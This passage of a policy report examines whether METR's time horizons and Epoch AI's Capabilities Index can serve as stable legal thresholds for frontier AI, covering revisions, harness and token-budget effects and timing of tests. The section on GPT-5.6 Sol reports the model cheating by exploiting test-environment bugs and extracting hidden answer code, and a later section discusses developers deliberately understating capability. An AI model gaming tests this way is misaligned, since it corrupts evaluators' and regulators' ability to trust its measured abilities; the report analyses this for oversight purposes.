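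Some of the errors reflected specialization, which a single score does not show. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

The paper also notes that the rankings broadly match users' experience, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3. This agreement is weaker evidence, since many users have presumably seen the same benchmark results.

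### Converting index points into a time horizon

A more demanding test was to predict METR's time horizons, which the index had not used. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and kept the rest for checking. The index predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median for individual benchmarks was 0.62, among the 18 that had enough data. The resulting formula, with the horizon in minutes, is:

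time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is on the paper's original scale, where o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives o3 a horizon of 108 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 110. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, but METR measured 137.

Under this formula, the time horizon doubles with each increase of ln(2) / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 in C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on this scale, so the 20 ECI points between the anchors correspond to 0.84 units of C, and one doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives a similar figure of roughly 5 points at the time of the index's launch.

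This relationship is useful for comparing trends but too loose for converting a particular model's score. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's. A legal threshold of four hours would therefore cover Claude Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5, while an ECI threshold would treat them alike. The difference in horizons may partly reflect Claude models' relative strength in coding, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

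### Leading scores and the rate of change

The highest scores in the September 2026 data were as follows.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

All four would exceed a threshold of 160, but each interval includes values below it. Stronger models have come out since. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

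The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for earlier kinds of model was 6 points a year. If the recent trend continued, the best score would reach about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

Other analyses also find that progress sped up in 2024, though they differ on how much and when. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that growth increased in the same month from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale.

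At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year implies that time horizons double about every four months. METR estimates a similar doubling time for the period since 2023 (131 days) and a shorter one for the period since 2024 (89 days). For the overall trend in their data, Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about five months in the main text and about four in a footnote, and their formula supports the four-month figure.

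If a legislature had set an ECI threshold of 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was the leading model, about 40 other models from ten developers would have reached it by mid-August 2026. They included Gemini 3 Flash and Inkling-Small, which were not considered frontier models in the summer of 2026.

Section 1 raised the possibility that a jump in a published score could trigger a regulator's review. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations in AI progress. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A false alarm would do little harm if it only led to a meeting, but it would be a poor reason to impose new duties automatically.

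Ho and colleagues also use the index to estimate how quickly compute thresholds become outdated. They calculate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, halving every four to five months. This is much faster than the nine-month estimate cited earlier. However, the new estimate is based on only three families of Llama models with four models each, and the plausible range runs from no decline to a fiftyfold one.

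### Separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular fields. For software engineering and mathematics, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and estimates each model's capability again using only the benchmarks in that field, with a minimum of two (Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*). The results stay on the general scale. If a model has a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, it does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere.

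The Cyber ECI adds cybersecurity benchmarks that are not in the general index. A model with enough results on those benchmarks can have a Cyber ECI even if it has no general score.

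## Do scores stay comparable as models improve and the measures are revised?

METR and Epoch AI designed their measures to outlast individual tests, and so far both have. METR's time horizon runs from about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, the ECI rises from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. Single benchmarks can't cover such a range, and they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

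AI models solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, within about 14 months of its launch. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. On the corrected set, Astra's score leaves about one problem unsolved.

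The table shows the ECI alongside earlier Tier 4 scores from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model | Release | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | below 10% | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% | 158.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 162.5 |

Tier 4 went from too hard to nearly too easy as models gained about 12 ECI points. A legal threshold based on Tier 4 would already need replacing, whereas the ECI can still rank future models. But a legal threshold also requires a given model's score to stay the same when METR or Epoch AI revises the measure.

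### New tasks in Time Horizon 1.1

When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, changing the human completion time for 26 of the updated tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons for the same models on both versions.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
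| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a law passed in the autumn of 2025 had covered every model with a horizon of at least three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt, with a horizon of 2 hours and 18 minutes. On January 29, 2026, nearly six months after its release, its score rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes, and the law would have covered it even though the model had not changed.

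METR notes that the new values generally fall within the old uncertainty intervals. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Those intervals describe how much a score might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 came from the old set. METR itself thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks that would have prevented this. (It also changed its testing software, which accounts for a relatively small share of the difference.)

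METR re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 previously scored models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been far from the frontier when they were released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were among those that did not get new scores. A regulator checking whether one of these models met a threshold set on version 1.1 would have had only a score from the previous version.

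But the revision was modest compared with the pace of progress. GPT-5's 55% increase is about 0.63 doublings, or two to three months of frontier progress at METR's recent doubling times of 89 to 131 days. Legislators who only want to cover roughly one generation of models could accept an error of this size, but it could cause a developer near the threshold to gain or lose its duties.

### The March 2026 correction and a 12-hour line

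METR's fitting procedure is meant to find the horizon and slope that make a model's observed successes and failures most likely. Until March 3, 2026, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the slope, a form of regularization, which statisticians use to avoid extreme estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons.

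Under a legal threshold of 12 hours, the correction alone would almost certainly have moved Claude Opus 4.6 from covered to exempt, 11 days after METR first published a horizon for the model on February 20. The corrected figure was 11 hours and 59 minutes, so a reduction of two minutes would have been enough. The mistake had inflated strong models' horizons, and the correction lowered them by no more than 20%, so the first figure must have been between about 12 and 15 hours.

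The one-minute margin is a coincidence, but METR also tried other ways of calculating the same model's horizon, and they moved it much further.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
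| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, with the adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

(The figure for a common slope is worked back from the percentage change that METR reports.)

In the second row, oddly, giving the model more successes lowers its score. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. If the model never failed an easy task but was otherwise identical, its 50% horizon would be about three hours shorter, and its 80% horizon would almost double, to over two hours. A developer should not gain or lose under a legal threshold for fixing careless mistakes in this way.

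Some evidence favours using a common slope. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on that family, the common slope did best. Switching to this more accurate method would cut the model's horizon by almost a third.

A few tasks can change a model's score substantially. Removing the public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40% because the model scored high on RE-Bench, whose five problems in this version are all public. For most other models, the change is only 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since Claude Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems like these.

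METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula. Most of these alternatives stay within the published interval, but the interval is so wide that this is easy to do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the correction, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A threshold of 12 hours requires far more precision than METR claims.

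### How ECI scores move without new tests

New benchmark results arrive often, and they can change a model's ECI even if nobody has retested the model. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and another 13 by July 8, and that seven of the latest additions feed into the index.

About 60 models appear in both Epoch AI's July table and a published table that uses the September data. Only four of their scores changed by more than a point between the two. This report's table includes two of those four, along with some smaller changes.

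| Model | July ECI | September ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 162.48 | +1.48 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 161.71 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 154.98 | −0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.07 | 154.61 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 155.07 | +0.35 |
| Muse Spark | 154.57 | 152.56 | −2.01 |

With a threshold of 155, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have left the law's scope between July and September, and GPT-5.2 Pro would have entered it. All three were at least four months old by July. First place also went from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was slightly ahead in July, to Claude Fable 5, which was slightly ahead in September.

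These changes are small. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, even Muse Spark's two-point drop equals less than two months of progress, and a typical change of under half a point less than two weeks. Differences can be larger over a longer period. In an older edition, GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 141.1 in September 2026. But the editions may treat reasoning settings differently, so some of that gap may not come from new data.

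The anchor models help keep the scale steady. According to its methodology, Epoch AI first calculates everything on a raw scale where the average benchmark difficulty is zero. Adding a very hard benchmark raises the average and so shifts every raw number. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 removes this shift, so scores change only relative to those two models. If Epoch AI chose different anchors, every score would change, but a regulator could convert an old threshold with a simple, known formula. No such formula exists for the changes in the table above, because each model moved by a different amount.

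The switch to a Bayesian method in November 2026, after both tables, replaced the best-fitting value with an average of plausible values. The two are close when the uncertainty is about equal in both directions, but in the September table, Qwen3-Max scored 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. If the Bayesian method finds a similar imbalance, the average will be higher than the best-fitting value, and the model's score will rise without any new test results. A statute that referred only to "the ECI" would leave unclear which definition applied.

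### An index that fell by eight points

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a composite called the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra's score on it fell from 61 to 53 when the company introduced version 4.3 in September 2026. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) shows Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. A law with a threshold of 60 would have covered Astra before the revision but no model after it.

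The Intelligence Index averages results across a set of tests, so replacing easy tests with hard ones lowers every model's score. A low score on a hard benchmark doesn't count against a model in the same way in the ECI, because the ECI also estimates the benchmark's difficulty. Adding harder tasks has a similarly limited effect on the time horizon, since failing a 20-hour task is little evidence of whether a model can do one-hour tasks. Legislators comparing composite indices should therefore check how each one handles a change of tests, which matters more for a fixed threshold than the number of tests.

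### Where METR's tasks run out

METR could measure the strongest models on version 1.1 for only about three months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), published weeks after version 1.1 came out, already described the tasks as nearly saturated. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report by The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

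To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails, and it has too few of the latter. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. With so few, one task that a model happens to be good at can change its average success rate in that range by up to 20 percentage points. There is no data beyond 30 hours, so the curve's shape there depends on the formula and on how the model did on shorter tasks.

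Errors in the human times add to this. METR believes that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest probably include many that METR has overestimated, because overestimates push tasks toward the top of the range. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. But capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

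Regulators can still apply a low threshold despite this ceiling. Mythos Preview's whole interval is above eight hours, so a regulator could be fairly confident that it met an eight-hour threshold without knowing its true horizon. The ceiling becomes a problem when legislators want to raise the threshold so that it again covers only the leading models. If the best model's horizon had kept doubling every 89 to 131 days after Claude Opus 4.6, it would have reached roughly 60 to 120 hours by December 2026. The version 1.1 tasks could not show which models met a threshold that high.

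A threshold based on the 80% horizon would have more room. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, almost four doublings short of the 16-hour limit. At the same rates, the leading model would reach that limit between early and mid-2027. Using the 80% horizon would therefore only delay the problem, and reasonable changes to the curve can alter that horizon by a factor of two.

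METR is also developing measures that do not depend on ever longer tasks with a pass mark. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and a human would achieve the same improvement (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). The model is better value than the human only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated horizons of $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster.

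Such a measure could keep separating models that solve every task in version 1.1, but it would not continue the old scale. Converting 12 hours into dollars would require testing the same models on both measures, and the conversion might still not hold for later models. METR assumed that human work costs $150 an hour. A change in wages or in the price of computation would change a model's score even if its abilities stayed the same.

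Another response, which Naam criticizes, is to estimate long horizons from ECI scores. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5 scores 7.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a horizon of about 34 hours. But the rule is too loose to convert a single model's score, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed, and METR can't check whether it holds for tasks this long. A law that used both measures to guard against errors in either would gain little from a horizon calculated from an ECI score.

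### What keeps the top of the ECI open

The ECI formula has no maximum, but the available benchmarks limit how well Epoch AI can tell strong models apart. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is already too high to count towards the minimum of four useful scores. Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding harder tests, and other organizations have to keep creating them.

Epoch AI and METR recently developed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models work alone for up to weeks at a time to rebuild real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July was 56%, which leaves room for stronger models to score higher. Such tests are presumably expensive, though, so fewer models are likely to be tested this way.

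A hard benchmark helps only if Epoch AI can place it on the same scale as easier ones. If every older model scores 0% on a new test and only the two newest score above 10%, the zeros show that the test is hard but not how hard. Its place on the scale depends almost entirely on the two newest models, whose own scores are uncertain. To link the tests well, Epoch AI needs several models with middling scores on both the new test and established ones.

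Fast progress makes such links harder to build. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, and Astra scored above 90% about ten months later. Models released between them provide most of the information about how Tier 4 compares with other benchmarks. If Epoch AI or outside testers don't test a few of these models in time, they may not be able to do so later, because developers withdraw old models. METR has already had this problem with earlier models, and the two ECI anchors will presumably become unavailable too. Their old results would remain in the data, but no one could run new tests on them, so each later model's score would depend on a longer chain of comparisons back to 150.

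### Uncertainty intervals expressed in months

A legislator may find it hard to judge whether an interval of six ECI points is wide. Dividing the interval by the annual rate of progress converts it to time. At 14 points a year, the leading model's score rises by six points in about five months. For METR's intervals, the equivalent is the number of doublings between the two ends multiplied by the doubling time. An interval from 5 to 66 hours spans log2(66 / 5) ≈ 3.7 doublings, which take 11 to 16 months at 89 to 131 days each.

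| Score | Interval | Width | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, time horizon | 170–729 minutes | 2.1 doublings | 6–9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, time horizon | 5–66 hours | 3.7 doublings | 11–16 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), time horizon | 8.5–55 hours | 2.7 doublings | 8–12 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, ECI in July | 158.4–170.3 | 11.9 points | 10 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, ECI in September | 159.0–164.9 | 5.9 points | 5 months |

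METR reports 95% intervals and Epoch AI reports 90% intervals, which accounts for some of the difference between them, but the ECI still places the strongest models more precisely. The ECI's intervals are less stable than its scores. Between July and September, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by 0.4 points and its interval shrank by half. GPT-5, an anchor, had a nine-point interval in the July table and none in the September table, so Epoch AI had evidently changed how it treated the anchors' uncertainty. A legal rule based on the lower end of an interval, for example, would need to specify how to calculate the interval as well as the score.

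*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, yet the two models' intervals overlap substantially. The ECI does only slightly better with this pair, since GPT-4's interval ends at 130.06, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score of 130.

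The essay somewhat overstates the problem. Much of the error is common to all models, so it can be clear which of two models ranks higher even when their intervals overlap.

All these conversions into months assume that the recent pace continues. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a METR investigation which found that, with Anthropic's unreleased models included, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier sped up from 14 points a year to 28, an interval of six points would represent two and a half months instead of five. The leading model would also pass any fixed threshold in half the time, so legislators could set thresholds more precisely in months but would have to revise them twice as often.

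## How much does a score depend on how the test is run?

The same model could get very different scores even if METR and Epoch AI never revised their measures again. A score depends not only on the model but also on its harness, its tools, the number of tokens it may use and the rule for marking its answers. If a statute specifies only a threshold, the tester chooses all of these.

The harness alone can change a score substantially. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three harnesses on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points. A model can also get the same score with two harnesses while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses on CORE-Bench, where models try to reproduce published research,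 but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. With the best available harness for each task, the model would have scored 100%.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks to find out which rankings would hold up under new conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular harness), but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1, because much of the uncertainty comes from having tried only a few harnesses. This is a difficulty for laws such as SB 53, which regulate models rather than systems.

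Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. This is a reason to prefer a broad index like the ECI to any single test.

METR's own results are more reassuring, because the choice between well-developed harnesses mattered little for the two models it tested. In February, METR (2026) compared its general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's harness did in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what chance would produce. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

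### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The marking rule mattered far more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

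| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The gap between the lowest and the highest is at least 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's recent doubling times. A 12-hour threshold would exempt Sol under the standard rule but cover it under the other two. Sol's rank among models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule's 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

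None of the three ways of scoring cheating works well in a statute. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so the law could exempt a model because of behaviour that ought to worry regulators. Counting it as success credits the model with work it hasn't done, since finding a hidden answer doesn't show that it could have produced one. (Breaking into the test environment may still be relevant to a law on cyberattacks.) Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

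Two testers could both follow METR's standard rule and still get different horizons. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, and testers also have to detect the cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but a developer could not have used it to predict its legal status, as it can with a numerical threshold.

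### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to infer the rules and goals. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published scores for the model of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two setups differ. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

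| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

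OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its explanation. METR may have found smaller differences because its harnesses restricted the models' memory less.

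ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and choosing a harness involves the same compromise. The adapter score is closer to what users, including malicious ones, can get from the model, but it depends on features that the developer controls and that differ between companies.

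Whichever harness a law uses, it has to apply the same one to every model. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. A regulator could make the same mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses when using a reference model, a named model whose score serves as the threshold. If Sol's 13.3% on the public puzzles were the threshold, Sol itself would score almost three times that under OpenAI's settings.

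The ECI combines benchmarks, but each score still comes from a particular harness, so the index has the same problem. If ARC-AGI-3 were in the index, Ho and colleagues' rule of using a model's highest result would mean using Astra's 99.9%. That is too high to count towards the minimum of four useful scores, though the 62.7% would count.

### Larger token budgets

Some models fail simply because they run out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, increasing the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the average score by about 12 percentage points, though the test included only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields,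 rose by a similar amount when the budget increased from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

A model's score also depends on whether it can try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 9 points when models received no feedback and 25 when they were told whether each answer was correct. Neither method is right for every use, because someone writing software can often check whether it works, while someone asking a factual question may have no way to check the answer.

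Fixing the token budget in law would make tests repeatable, but the scores could become less informative as models improve. The two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while newer ones generally kept improving with more tokens. A fixed budget would therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Raising the budget later would mean retesting the older models or comparing scores from different budgets.

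McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of just one. Results at large budgets show what well-funded users could achieve, and results at small budgets show what people with few resources could. A law aimed at states or criminal organizations might therefore need to specify a larger test budget than one aimed at individuals.

### When developers want a lower score

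Developers now benefit from high scores. OpenAI, for example, advertises Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on its launch page. If a score triggered expensive duties, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to prefer a lower score. It could deliberately make a model appear less capable than it is, during either training or testing.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest four countermeasures as part of a composite score they designed for the EU AI Act. One is for the regulator to prescribe how to run each test, which leaves a developer little room to influence the result. For question-and-answer benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the prompt style, the number of runs and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

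A prescribed procedure is less effective for agent tests, in which a model uses tools to complete a task. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that it may be easier to understate performance in these tests. They would require only basic tools for running commands, executing Python and editing files. They argue that a regulator needs to know how models compare, not the best each could do. But Hardy and colleagues found that the choice of harness can also change the ranking. A common harness would hold every developer to the same rule, but it might suit one company's models much better than another's.

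Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban developers from training on test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. They expect statistical analysis and whistleblowers to reveal violations. The ban is worth having but would be hard to enforce, because developers need the questions to test their own models. Public questions can also end up in training data by accident. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a score carries less information once a benchmark has deteriorated in this way, so regulators need to monitor the benchmarks as well as the models. Hidden test sets, which Hobbhahn and colleagues also mention, would protect better against this, but the regulator or a trusted tester would have to run them.

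The most promising countermeasure is to let the regulator's result prevail if it is substantially higher than the developer's. A developer would then gain little from understating a model's abilities, provided the regulator had the access and staff to check. However, the rule applies only if the regulator used "the same methods the model provider has claimed". A developer could therefore avoid being overruled by openly choosing a weak harness, unless the rules prescribed a good one. For example, if the developer reported Astra's 62.7%, a regulator repeating that test would not discover the 99.9%.

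The regulator would also have to allow for chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of 15 in a repeat run with identical settings. If a regulator ran a small test many times and kept the best result, luck alone would take some models over the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage low scores, because customers may take them as a sign of a poor model. This works only if customers and regulators see the same score. A developer with two genuine results could advertise the higher one and report the lower one unless the law required it to disclose both. Reputation is also a weak deterrent near a threshold, where scoring one point lower might lose the developer few sales but free it from an expensive legal duty. It offers almost no protection when a company uses a model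 only internally, since that model has no customers.

### Before, during and after release

A developer can test a model before training ends by using checkpoints, saved versions of the unfinished model. But a low score at one checkpoint is weak evidence of how the next will score. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A duty that applied during training would therefore require repeated tests or a forecast.

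*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forecast the capabilities of OpenAI's models by extrapolating, taking into account expectations the company had shared privately. But METR gave that model a 50% time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes, so the starting point for the forecast was already uncertain by the equivalent of 6 to 10 months of progress. A forecast might justify closer monitoring or better security, but it is a poor basis for treating a model as having already crossed a threshold.

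Scores can be available before release if the developer cooperates. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, 13 days before the release date that Epoch AI lists. By then, OpenAI was evidently using the model internally, because METR's assessment drew on incidents from internal deployments. If a duty had to apply before internal use, the developer would have to limit access to the finished model to testers until it had a score. METR's usual one or two weeks of testing would then delay the developer's own use of the model.

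A score can also become outdated after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Developers may train the model further, change how several copies of it work together, or make it cheaper to run. OpenAI's two settings almost tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles without changing the model. A software update could therefore take a model over the threshold after a regulator had exempted it.

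Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions each finding depends on and having the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Retesting after every update would be excessive, so regulators would also need criteria for which changes require it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already has criteria for deciding when one model is "similarly safe" to another. Brundage and colleagues say comparable criteria will be needed for changes to a product whose underlying model stays the same.

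Regulators could detect some changes without relying on developers to report them. For example, a tool called stampr-AI checks whether the model behind an online service has changed. It would be less useful when another company builds a better harness around an unchanged model. Even the model's developer might not know that the score had risen in that case.

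## Do general scores identify models that pose specific hazards?

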